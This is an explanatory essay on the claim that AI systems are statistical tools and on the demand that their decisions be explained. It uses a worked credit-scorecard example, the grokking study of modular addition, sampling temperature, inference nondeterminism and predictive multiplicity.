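# AI systems as statistical tools and the demand that their decisions be explained

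## The claim, the demand and the terms they use

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are now used in decisions about loans, hiring, medical treatment and school places. Most are built with machine learning, in which a program adjusts a mathematical function until its outputs agree reasonably well with the recorded outcomes of past cases. The function is a *model*, and each input to it, such as a person's income, is a *feature*. A bank's model turns facts about an applicant into a probability that the applicant will not repay. A language model, like the one behind ChatGPT, turns a text into probabilities for the next word or piece of a word, and produces its answers one such piece at a time. Because the outputs come from regularities in data and are often probabilities, people commonly describe AI systems as statistical or probabilistic tools, frequently adding "only" or "just".

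Sources of quite different kinds describe AI systems as statistical tools. Wenke (2026), in *Erklärbare KI*, an article for the University of Bremen's magazine, writes that neural networks find patterns in billions of data points and decide on the basis of probabilities, and that their decision paths are hard to retrace. The popular version for language models is "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means involving chance), a phrase from the title of a 2021 paper on the harms of such models. *Unsafe AI for Education* (2025), an interview with Emily Bender, who helped coin the phrase, discusses its influence since then. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, uses more sober wording in *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023), which has been under review since a new data law of June 2025. It notes that many AI outputs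 about people are no more than a "statistically informed guess", and tells organisations to label them as such in their records. The ICO's *About this guidance* adds that much of its advice on AI applies equally to statistical models whose users would not call them AI. This is sensible, since lenders used statistics to predict defaults well before machine learning became popular.

Some people conclude from the description that a statistical tool has no reasons, so asking for them is a mistake. Others conclude that a tool that cannot give reasons must not decide anything important.

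The case for not asking AI systems for reasons is easiest to make about language models. *Black Box Deployed* (2025), a paper on artificial moral agents, contrasts them with older AI programs that applied explicit rules and could therefore cite the rule. A language model has learned correlations and its output is probabilistic, so asking it for a human-like explanation based on rules assumes a kind of reasoning that it may not do. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the related point that nobody researching explainable AI expects a machine to explain its reasoning as a person would, because that would take far more moral autonomy than people now ascribe to machines. Both works are about the machine, and a bank that uses one may still owe its applicants reasons, since the bank chose the tool and how to use its output.

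A committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, made one of the strongest versions of the opposite demand. The UK Government's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018) contains the committee's recommendations and the replies to them. The committee thought it unacceptable to deploy any AI system that could substantially affect a person's life unless the system could generate "a full and satisfactory explanation for the decisions it will take". It accepted that this might delay the deployment of deep neural networks. Yet it also conceded that full technical transparency was difficult and perhaps impossible for some systems, and often would not help anyone. The UK Government answered that too much emphasis on transparency could deter development. Its health department feared that patients would lose access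 to diagnostic tools built on deep learning, and preferred techniques that work around the problem, such as showing how heavily an algorithm weighs each input.

Another objection is that a right to explanation is unfair to the institutions that use AI systems. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe critics who would radically revise or reject such a right because, they argue, it would require more openness than service industries, public policy or even good scientific practice now provide. Human decision-makers often explain themselves badly too. This objection bears on how much explanation to require, but it does not support the idea that users need not explain a decision because their tool is statistical.

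Both conclusions assume that an output is hard to account for *because* it is statistical. A very small model is enough to test this assumption.

### A scorecard and one applicant

Suppose that a bank predicts defaults with the following scorecard (the numbers are invented, and rounder than real ones):

log-odds of default = −4.0 + 0.7 × missed payments + 0.04 × debt-to-income ratio (in percent) − 0.1 × years at address

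The debt-to-income ratio is the share of a person's income that goes to paying debts. The odds of default are the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment, so a 20% risk means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Statisticians use them because a sum of this kind can be any number, positive or negative, whereas a probability must be between 0 and 1.

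An applicant has missed 2 payments, has a ratio of 45% and has lived at the same address for 1 year. The log-odds are −4.0 + 1.4 + 1.8 − 0.1 = −0.9. Log-odds of *s* correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so the applicant's risk is 1/(1 + e^0.9), or 28.9%. The bank lends only if the risk is at most 20%, so it refuses the loan.

A program has *fitted* the four numbers in the formula to the bank's records of past loans. For any choice of the four numbers, the formula assigns a probability to what each past borrower did. The program multiplies these probabilities together and looks for the four numbers that make the product as large as possible. Suppose a past borrower had exactly the applicant's features, and the program tries 0.8 instead of 0.7 for missed payments. The predicted risk of default rises from 28.9% to 33.2%. The new number fits the case better if this borrower defaulted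 and worse if the borrower repaid, since the probability of repayment has dropped from 71.1% to 66.8%. Every loan in the records pulls the numbers one way or the other, and at the fitted values these pulls balance.

So nobody at the bank decided that a missed payment should count for 0.7, but people did decide which features to include, which past loans to learn from, and what counts as a default. Other choices might have produced a model that is just as accurate overall but gives this applicant a different risk. Researchers call this *predictive multiplicity*. The bank sets the 20% limit separately from the fitting, presumably based on what a default costs and what a good loan earns.

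This scorecard is purely statistical, since it summarises past frequencies and outputs a probability. If it is also *calibrated*, meaning that its probabilities match observed frequencies, then about 29 in every 100 applicants with a risk of 28.9% will default. Yet anyone with a calculator can follow the applicant's case from input to output and see, for instance, that one missed payment instead of two would have lowered the risk to 16.8%. Such a formula is called logistic regression, which Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, counts among the models that a suitably trained person can understand as they stand. A model of this sort is a *readable model*, which the literature mostly calls "interpretable".

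A neural network also uses fitted numbers to turn features into an output, but it has millions or more, arranged in layers that each work on the results of the previous layer. Unlike the 0.7 for a missed payment, none of these numbers has a meaning of its own.

### Why people cannot account for an output

A *black box* is a model whose outputs people cannot account for. The term does not distinguish between the quite different reasons why they cannot, which the sociologist Jenna Burrell classified in a 2016 article on opacity in machine learning.

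One is secrecy. If the bank withholds its formula, as a trade secret or to stop applicants from gaming it, even a formula with four numbers is a black box to the applicant. Sometimes the bank can't see how the decision was made either. Ana Jankov and Dominic Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, point out that the organisation with the duty to explain a decision often does not hold the evidence needed to do so. According to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains, reliance on another company's proprietary model can stop anyone outside that company from tracing an output back through the model.

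Another of Burrell's reasons is a lack of expertise. Even if the bank publishes its full formula, an applicant who doesn't know what a logarithm is may not understand it. Górski finds that consumers tend to get either too little information (a general notice that some AI system was involved) or too much (formulas and weights that aren't related to the consumer's own situation).

Burrell's remaining reason is a mismatch between how a model works and how people reason. One of the article's examples is a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. A person asked to tell an 8 from a 1 might look for closed loops or a vertical bar. The network does not divide the task into parts like these, because training sets its numbers to whatever values get the digits right. Disclosure and a course in statistics would not be enough to overcome this mismatch, since the developers can already inspect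 the network and already know statistics. *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* (Beisbart, 2026) reports that computer scientists themselves find it hard to tell why a system answered a particular input as it did.

The three problems have different remedies. A disclosure rule or an inspector with access overcomes secrecy, and someone who can explain the model in plain language overcomes readers' lack of expertise. Only the mismatch requires new technical methods or a different model. None of the three arises merely because a model is statistical. The scorecard can be kept secret, and its readers may lack the expertise to understand it, but in its present form the mismatch hardly affects it.

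### What there is to explain

The word "explanation" is used as loosely as "black box". *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) notes that the terminology is inconsistent. It uses "explainability" for roughly what a well-known taxonomy by Zachary Lipton calls "interpretability", and keeps "interpretability" mainly for explanations computed afterwards. Guillaud (2026), in *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable*, asks whether explainability is supposed to improve the model or to say why decisions turn out as they do. In the sense that matters for a refused applicant, an *explanation* is an account either of why a model gave an output or of why somebody took a decision.

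An explanation of *the model in general* shows which features count, and how much, across all cases. For the scorecard, the formula is the explanation. Technical writers call such explanations "global".

An explanation of one output, such as why this applicant came out at 28.9%, is called "local". With a readable model, one looks at the sum. For any other model, somebody has to compute a *post-hoc explanation*, which is made after the fact and from outside the model. Two kinds are common. An *attribution* gives each feature a share of the credit for the output; in Górski's example, an age of 55 contributed 40% towards a rejection. A *counterfactual explanation* identifies a change in the inputs that would have changed the output, such as one fewer missed payment.

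*The final decision.* The bank's refusal is a further step, since a bank with a 30% limit would have accepted the same applicant at the same 28.9%. Even a good explanation of the 28.9% therefore does not explain the refusal. That also requires the limit and the bank's reasons for it, and it may matter whether an employee could have overruled the score and why nobody did. Górski goes further and argues that a consumer needs a justification, which shows that the decision meets legal, procedural and social norms, whatever happened inside the model.

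The view that there are no reasons to give looks much weaker once these objects are distinguished. At most, it fits single outputs of a model that suffers from Burrell's mismatch. People at the bank decided to use that model and to refuse at 20%, and they can be asked for their reasons. The Lords' demand also has a problem, because they wanted the system to explain decisions, and no model, however readable, contains the bank's reasons for setting its limit.

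The committee's word "full" is also a problem. An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes what the model did, and a plausible explanation can be unfaithful. *Black Box Deployed* warns that a language model's explanation of its answer may not reflect the process that produced the answer. The same doubt applies to a *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that many language models write before they answer. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) offers a mathematical proof that four things cannot all hold at once: a complex environment, good performance, an explanation that people can read, and complete faithfulness. The paper recommends giving up completeness and explaining the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for the use in question. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion through philosophical argument. It argues that neural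 networks perform well partly because nobody required them to be explainable, but that a liberal society could not accept making no attempt to explain them, given the harm that discriminatory systems do to people who already suffer injustice.

### Who is asking

What counts as a good explanation depends on who wants it and why. *What explainable AI is, why it matters*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, says that an explanation clear to a data scientist may confuse a judge. In the applicant's case, at least four people might have questions.

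| Who asks | A typical question | What the answer has to explain |
|---|---|---|
| The affected person | Why did the bank refuse me, and did it make a mistake? | The decision, and the output behind it |
| The decision-maker, such as a loan officer | Should I rely on 28.9% for this applicant? | The output |
| The auditor | Does the scorecard work as well for one group of applicants as for another, and may the bank use these features? | The model in general, and the bank's rules for using it |
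| The developer | Has the model picked up a pattern that will not hold next year? | The model, often by way of single outputs that went wrong |

Huang and Grote divide the labour in a similar way. Whether a model is reliable and fair enough to use at all depends on its whole track record. Ordinary people cannot be expected to judge this, but they are entitled to an assurance that competent experts have done so. The affected person's own interest is in the single case, and includes both recourse and contestability. *Recourse* is what a person can change to get a different decision next time; a rejected job applicant might learn that one more internship would have led to an interview. *Contestability* is the ability to show that the decision already taken was wrong and have it reversed. The law grants affected persons some of each, but information that helps with one may not help with the other.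 An applicant turned down over two missed payments can plan for next year if told to miss fewer. But if one of those payments belongs to someone else with the same name, the applicant needs to see the record.

The burden of proof also shifts. Huang and Grote make a model's developers and the authorities that use it responsible for showing that it is reliable, while in a challenge to a single decision the affected person has to find the error.

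## Working out in what sense a system is statistical

People who call an AI system statistical may mean any of several things, which bear on explanation in different ways. Four questions separate them:

1. Did its developers fit it to data by minimising an average error?
2. Does it output probabilities?
3. Did it learn a table of correlations or a procedure?
4. Do people trust it because of its error rate over test cases?

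The answers differ between the scorecard, a neural network that reads handwritten digits, and a language model.

### Four questions, three systems

Practitioners usually turn the aim of fitting, a high probability for the recorded outcomes, into an average error that the program has to make small, the *cross-entropy loss*:

L = −(1/n) × Σᵢ ln p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here n is the number of recorded cases, xᵢ is the features of case i, yᵢ is what happened in that case, and p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability the model gave that outcome. Suppose a past borrower had the applicant's features, so the scorecard predicts a 28.9% risk of default. This borrower adds 1.24 to the sum if they defaulted, but only 0.34 if they repaid, because the model gave repayment a higher probability. If 29 out of 100 such borrowers defaulted, their average loss is 0.602. If the scorecard used 0.8 instead of 0.7 for a missed payment,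 the predicted risk would rise to 33.2% and the average loss to 0.606. The loss is smallest when the predicted risk equals the share of borrowers who defaulted, so minimising it pushes a model towards calibration, at least on the data used for fitting.

The same formula applies to the digit reader and the language model. For the digit reader, x is an image and y is the digit it shows. For the language model, x is a stretch of text and y is the next piece of a word. Developers then train language models further, for instance to get good ratings from human judges. This further training uses an average score instead of cross-entropy, but it is still fitting. If a loan officer set the scorecard's four numbers by judgement, the formula would be just as simple, but it would not be fitted to data.

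All three systems output probabilities. The scorecard produces one, the digit reader produces ten (one for each digit), and the language model produces one for every piece of a word that might come next. Users often see only the final result, such as the most likely digit or a finished text. A language model's probabilities are also easy to misread, because they concern which piece of text comes next, and a sentence that is a very likely continuation can still be false.

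The third question depends on the difference between a table of correlations and a procedure. A table records which inputs went with which outcomes, while a procedure works out the answer in steps, so it can stay right for inputs unlike any in the data. A pupil who has memorised the times tables has a table, and one who can do long multiplication has a procedure. The scorecard is close to a table, since each number summarises how one feature was associated with default among past borrowers, given the other features. If the applicant had lived at the same address for 40 years, the formula would output a risk of 0.8%, whether or not the bank had ever lent to anyone like that.

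The digit reader is harder to classify. People chose the scorecard's features, but a neural network computes further features of its own from the raw pixels. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, considers this largely what sets neural networks apart, and gives the example of photographs of faces. Two faces turned at the same angle may differ in nearly every pixel, but a network trained to predict the angle can learn to represent them by similar numbers in its later layers. Many ordinary models compute w·φ(x), a weighted sum of features φ that somebody fixed in advance. A neural network computes w·φ(x, v), where training sets both the weights w and the numbers v inside the features. The network therefore learns more than a table of pixel correlations, but a person may not recognise the features it learns.

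A low error rate can be enough reason to trust a system. In the mid-1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to detect chlorine in chemical compounds from their mass spectra, which trained chemists had to examine by hand. *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) describes building a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, from 25,000 compounds of known structure and testing it on 5,000 others. It was right about 95% of the compounds with chlorine and 95% of those without. The case for using the tree was its accuracy on compounds that had not been used to build it. The same kind of evidence supports using a digit reader, and Breiman reports that a neural network made for one set of handwritten American postcodes misread 5.1% of the test images.

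| | Scorecard | Digit reader | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted by minimising an average error? | Yes, to past loans | Yes, to labelled images | Yes, to text, and then to ratings and other rewards |
| Outputs probabilities? | One, the risk of default | Ten, one for each digit | One for each possible next piece of text |
| Correlations or a procedure? | Correlations, visible in the formula | Learned features, which may match no human description | Unclear in general; it may differ from task to task |
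| Trusted because of error rates? | Partly, since people can also read it | Almost entirely | Mostly, though people can check some outputs one by one |

### What statisticians make of AI

Breiman's article is best known for dividing statistics into two cultures. In the *data modelling* culture, a statistician assumes that nature produces outcomes by a formula of a certain form plus random noise, estimates the formula's numbers from data, and draws conclusions from them. In the *algorithmic* culture, a statistician treats nature's workings as unknown and accepts any function that predicts new cases well. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the first culture and thought their habits had done real damage. When Breiman described the decision tree method to a statistician friend in the late 1970s, the friend first asked, "What's the model for the data?"

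Breiman mainly objected that conclusions drawn from a fitted formula are about the formula's mechanism rather than nature's. In one study of university salaries, the coefficient for gender was statistically significant, and people took this as strong evidence of discrimination. But few had asked whether the formula matched how salaries were determined.

The scorecard can belong to either of Breiman's cultures. Breiman lists logistic regression among the data models, and a bank treats the scorecard as one if it says that missed payments *make* people default. Another bank could use the same four numbers and say only that the formula sorts applicants well. This is a claim about prediction, and it needs much less evidence than a claim about what causes default.

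In a reply published with Breiman's article, David Cox, one of the leading statisticians of the time, accepted that a black box may be the better choice for short-term economic forecasts or flood warnings, where new cases closely resemble old ones. But many predictions, such as what would happen to cancer rates if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays, require some understanding of the process behind the data. Lending probably falls in between, since next month's applicants will resemble last year's until a recession comes.

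The algorithmic culture has since grown into modern AI, and some statisticians claim the whole field as their own. Fokoué (2025), in *No Intelligence Without Statistics*, argues that the core of AI "is, and has always been, statistical". The best evidence for this is a set of mathematical equivalences. Logistic regression is a neural network with a single layer. Minimising cross-entropy is maximum likelihood estimation, which the statistician Ronald Fisher formalised in 1922. Even *attention*, the part of a language model that determines how much each earlier word counts, has the form of a statistical method from 1964, which estimates an unknown value as a weighted average of known ones:

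estimate at x = Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) yᵢ / Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

K measures how similar two cases are. In the older method a statistician chooses K, whereas a language model learns its measure of similarity from data.

These equivalences are real, but "always" is too strong. Much early AI research relied on logic and hand-written rules, and Arthur Samuel's 1959 term "machine learning" marked a contrast with that approach. The American Statistical Association's *Statement on The Role of Statistics in Data Science and Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is more modest. It claims a "central role" for statistics, but says that AI also relies heavily on mathematics and computer science.

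Statisticians also disagree about whether large models follow the rules of statistics. *"Rebuilding" Statistics in the Age of AI* (Donoho, Kang and colleagues, 2026) records a 2024 debate among leading statisticians. One panellist, Xihong Lin, recalled thinking that ChatGPT had to be *overfitting* because it had far more adjustable numbers than data. An overfitted model has adapted to accidents of its data and fails on anything new. Lin also asked what population such a model describes. Statisticians normally reason from a sample to a defined population, such as all applicants to one bank, but text gathered from countless websites isn't a sample of any defined population. Another panellist, Eric Xing, was happy to do without such concepts. Xing held that a winemaker who reliably makes good wine by an inherited process has knowledge as legitimate as a chemist's.

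Wilson's answer to the worry about overfitting is that learning theory has had the tools to deal with it for decades. One of them is a bound on how much worse a model can do on new cases than on the old ones. For error rates, a simple version is:

R ≤ R̂ + √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

R is the error rate on new cases, R̂ is the error rate on the n cases used for fitting, C is the number of bits needed to store the model, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose the scorecard stores each of its four numbers in 16 bits, 64 bits in all, and the bank fitted it to 10,000 past loans. With δ = 0.05, the square root comes to 0.049, so the error rate on new applicants is very probably at most 4.9 percentage points higher than on the old loans. For a network with a million such numbers, the square root comes to more than 23, so the bound guarantees nothing, because an error rate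 cannot exceed 1.

But C can be the size of the model after compression. Wilson points out that trained networks compress surprisingly well, that larger ones often compress better than smaller ones, and that researchers have obtained meaningful bounds even for models with billions of adjustable numbers. Wilson also reproduces other supposed mysteries of deep learning with simple linear models.

This makes a good case that neural networks are statistical in how people fit them and in why they can be expected to work, but it does not settle what they learn. The bound depends only on an error rate, a size and a number of cases, so two models that work in entirely different ways can have the same guarantee. The bound also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones, which was Cox's concern.

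### Two ways of deflating language models

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) makes the best-known argument that language models are *only* statistical. It describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", guided by probabilities and without reference to meaning. It argues that language pairs forms with meanings, while the training data contain only forms. People in conversation also rely on guesses about what the other person believes and intends, and nothing in the training involved sharing thoughts with a listener. It concludes that any meaning in the output comes from the reader. The paper also cites experiments in which researchers removed accidental cues from tests of language understanding and showed that the models of the time had been relying on them.

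The paper also argues that synthetic text can enter a conversation without anyone being accountable for its truth. This point holds whatever one thinks about meaning. If a bank lets a language model write its refusal letters, somebody at the bank has to answer for their contents.

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) also call language models statistical models, which estimate how probable long sequences of words are. But they think this makes the models important. They compare the models to market prices, which compress a vast amount of information about what people want and what things cost into a number that buyers can use without knowing any of it. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier letter writers. Farrell and colleagues reject the idea that such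 models are intelligent agents. *AI as Social Technology*, a later text that builds on this work, calls that idea a category error.

Farrell and colleagues also conclude that large models tend to be most accurate in common situations and least accurate in rare or new ones, because developers design them to reproduce the probabilities in their data well on average. Such a model may therefore be less accurate about a loan applicant with an unusual history.

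Both arguments infer what a model is or can do from how developers trained it. Critics reply that a training objective rewards low error however the model achieves it, which could be with a lookup table or a procedure. It is an empirical question which of these a network has learned, and researchers have answered it in detail for one small network.

### A network that learned to add

Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 37, which is 150 minus one full turn. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to do this addition on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, then tested it on the rest. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 5 comes between 4 and 6.

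The model soon memorised the training pairs, getting every one right but doing badly on pairs it had never received. Then, after about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on those other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a delayed jump *grokking*.

The team then took the trained network apart and found that it was using trigonometry. It turns each number *a* into a position on a circle, given by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that determines how far round the circle each step goes. To add two numbers, it combines their positions by identities familiar from school:

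cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it scores each possible answer *c* by cos(w(a+b−c)), which is largest when *c* is the correct sum.

With k = 14, for instance, 100 lies at 140.2° and 50 at 70.1°. Adding the angles gives 210.3°, which is where 37 lies. One circle is not enough, because the wrong answer 45 lies only 3.2° from 37 and scores 0.998, while 37 scores 1. The network therefore used five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added up the scores. If all five count equally, 37 scores 5 and 45 scores about 1.4.

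There is strong evidence that the network works this way. A sum of five such cosine terms accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores, and replacing the scores with this sum lowered the error on the test pairs. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, the network's performance fell to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly.

So the same training run produced first a table and then a procedure. The objective alone was not enough to produce the procedure, since the jump occurred only with an additional penalty that keeps a network's numbers small. The result counts against one part of the parrot argument, the idea that form can yield only surface patterns, because the network had only forms to learn from and still recovered the circular structure that the symbols stand for. The experiment does not address the part about intention to communicate,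 which the network lacked.

Later work has complicated this account without overturning it, finding that networks trained with different settings add in different ways, and that a single network sometimes uses two methods side by side. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that these are all versions of one abstract method. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and the correct answer is the one on which the frequencies agree. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the trigonometric method in a model that generates images, too.

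*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks trained on multiplication learn a sparse, readable method: they use a kind of logarithm to turn multiplication into addition, much as people once did with slide rules. Multiplication had looked like a counterexample because the networks' inner workings seemed to involve all frequencies at once, with no readable method. That was because earlier analysis had used a mathematical tool suited to addition, and the method became visible with the tool suited to multiplication.

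A learned procedure is still a product of statistics. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes how frequencies compete within each part of the network, and which one wins depends on the random values at the start of training. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) examines which statistics of the training data lead the network to this solution.

Findings about addition may not apply to loans. Addition has an exact rule, and a network that finds it makes no errors. There is no such rule for predicting who will default, so a credit model can at best approximate the effects of many interacting causes, many of which are not in its data. Language models perform both kinds of task, and researchers have traced some of their mechanisms too.

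### Proofs found with AI in 2026

Some AI outputs from autumn 2026 are hard to reconcile with the idea that a statistical system can only rearrange its data. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) reported that he had found it with Claude, the company's language model. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) reports computer checks that confirmed it, along with a 76,000-line version posted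 on 25 November.

Alpöge guided the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end, according to a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). By contrast, Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) that an internal Claude model found the core of a new algorithm with no human input. The algorithm refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long it takes to solve certain logic problems. OpenAI's AI refuted the same hypothesis that month, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026).

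Nobody had these results before, so no training text can have contained them. And a system that stitched symbols together haphazardly would have practically no chance of producing a long argument in which every step follows. The proofs therefore rule out a strong reading of "only statistics", that a model fitted to text is limited to what the text already says. They also show that the tendency to do worst on what is new, which Farrell and colleagues describe, is not a fixed limit.

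These results do not show how the models arrived at the proofs, since almost any process may produce a correct proof. They also do not show that a model's unchecked output is reliable. A proof checker rejects every faulty attempt, so a system that fails often can still end up with a flawless proof. People trust these results because the checker applies fixed logical rules, whatever the models' error rates. People must still judge whether the formal statement matches what Riemann meant.

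A lender cannot use this solution, because nobody has a formal statement of what makes a refusal correct. People also expect reasons both to justify a conclusion and to be possible to follow, and a proof can do the first without the second. In its original form, the proof completely justifies the theorem, and each of its 17 million lines is open to inspection, but hardly anyone could follow it from beginning to end. Reading one line per second without sleeping would take more than six months.

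### What the answers mean for explanation

If a program fitted the model, a missed payment counts for 0.7 because of the records of past borrowers and people's choices about those records. The bank can describe both, even if its model is a neural network. The program minimises the model's average error, and an average over 10,000 loans barely changes if the model is badly wrong about twenty of them. An applicant with an unusual history therefore has good reason to ask how many similar borrowers the records contain.

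A decision based on a probability can still be explained, as the scorecard shows, but the probability makes the bank's position more awkward. If the scorecard is calibrated, a risk of 28.9% means that about 71 in 100 such applicants would repay, and the bank refuses all 100. An applicant can't learn this from a letter that gives only "high risk of default" as the reason.

What an explanation of a model's output can look like depends on whether the model has learned correlations or a procedure. If it has learned correlations, the explanation is a list of features and their weights, plus the fact that these features went with default in the past. That doesn't show that the features cause default, or that the applicant is careless with money. If the model has learned a procedure, the explanation would have to describe the steps, as it does for the network that adds. Finding those steps took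 a detailed analysis of a tiny network with one exactly defined task, and a bank can't count on anyone doing the same for a large model. But the multiplication case suggests that when analysts find no steps in a network, it may still contain some that they missed because they were looking for them in the wrong terms.

An error rate is a reason to use a model, but it applies equally to everyone the model scores, so it does not show whether the model was right about a particular loan applicant. When a machine misreads a postcode, anyone can look at the envelope and correct it. When a bank refuses a loan, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid, so the bank's records do not show which refusals were mistaken. The applicant can only challenge the facts about them, the calculation and the bank's rules.

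## Working out where chance enters and what a probability says about one person

A language model may give two different answers to the same question, while the scorecard outputs 28.9% for the applicant every time the bank runs it. People call both systems probabilistic, but the word can mean that software picks an output at random, that the arithmetic varies slightly from run to run, that chance influenced the training, or that nobody knows what the applicant will do. Each of these has a different effect on what a bank can explain.

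### Drawing an output at random

Suppose that the bank has a language model read each applicant's file and recommend what to do. For this applicant, the model computes a score of 2 for "refuse", 1 for "refer to a loan officer" and 0 for "approve". Software then turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ/T)

Here sᵢ is the score of option i, and T is a setting called the *temperature*. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 66.5% for refusing, 24.5% for referring and 9.0% for approving. At 0.5 they are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. Lowering the temperature makes the highest-scoring option more likely, and at temperature 0 the software always takes it.

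Picking an option according to these probabilities is called *sampling*. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, it refuses if the number is below 0.665, refers the case if the number is between 0.665 and 0.910, and approves if it is higher. When a language model writes a longer text, the software draws a new number for every piece of a word.

An output chosen by sampling can still be explained. Why "refuse" scored highest is a question about the model, whatever the temperature. The random number the software drew, say 0.41, fully explains why it then picked "refuse", and the bank can record that number and repeat the draw.

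But this is a bad reason for refusing a loan. Another applicant with an identical file might have drawn 0.95 and been given the loan. Lotteries can be fair when people have equal claims to something scarce, such as places at a popular school, but a bank that says it assesses risk has not told its applicants that they are in a lottery. The bank can avoid the problem by setting the temperature to 0, and if it doesn't, it should be able to explain why.

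### Getting different answers at temperature 0

Even at temperature 0, the same question often produces different answers, though it should always produce the same one. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the AI developer Thinking Machines, reports that the language model Qwen3-235B produced 80 different answers when given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 pieces of text. Then 992 put the physicist's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". Both are true, but each piece depends on everything before it, so the answers diverged further.

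The differences come from rounding. A computer stores a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can matter. If it adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from itself and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. The order varies mainly because servers process requests from many users together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. An applicant's output can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server at the time. A common theory was that the order varies because many processors work in parallel and finish at unpredictable times, but when Thinking Machines repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip, the results were identical.

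The fix was to rewrite the affected operations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 texts were then identical. This fix makes the model slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

Rounding can directly change a recommendation only if two options are nearly tied, and scores of 2 and 1 are not. It may matter more if the model writes a long chain of thought first, because one different word near the beginning can change what follows. For a bank, this is an engineering problem, and both its cause and what it takes to fix it are known. Fixing it lets an auditor rerun the applicant's file and get the same output the bank got, which makes an explanation easier to check. But even if the model refuses the applicant in all of 1,000 runs, that doesn't show why it refused.

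### Equally accurate models that disagree

Chance also enters before anyone applies for a loan. A neural network's training starts from random numbers and usually goes through the data in random order. The scorecard is less affected by this, since one formula normally fits a given set of records best. But luck partly determines which loans are in the records. Suppose another three years of lending had produced 0.5 instead of 0.7 for a missed payment and −0.3 instead of −0.1 for a year at the same address, and this second scorecard is just as accurate. The applicant's log-odds would be −4.0 + 1.0 + 1.8 − 0.3 = −1.5. That is a risk of 18.2%, so the bank would lend.

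To measure this predictive multiplicity, researchers collect the models that are about as accurate as the best one:

R = {g : acc(g) ≥ acc(g₀) − ε}

Here g₀ is the best model, acc is accuracy and ε is a tolerance, such as one percentage point. R is known as the *Rashomon set*, because Breiman named the effect after a 1950 film in which several people give incompatible accounts of the same crime. Researchers count disagreement within the set in several ways:

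- *Ambiguity* is the share of people about whom at least two of the models disagree.
- The *conflict ratio* is the share of models that are in the minority about one particular person. If 70 out of 100 scorecards refuse the applicant and 30 accept, it is 30%.
- *Pairwise agreement* is the chance that two different models picked at random give a person the same answer. For the same applicant, it is 57.6%.

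For models that output risks, *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) takes the gap between each person's highest and lowest risk and averages it over everyone. The applicant's gap between the two scorecards is 10.7 percentage points.

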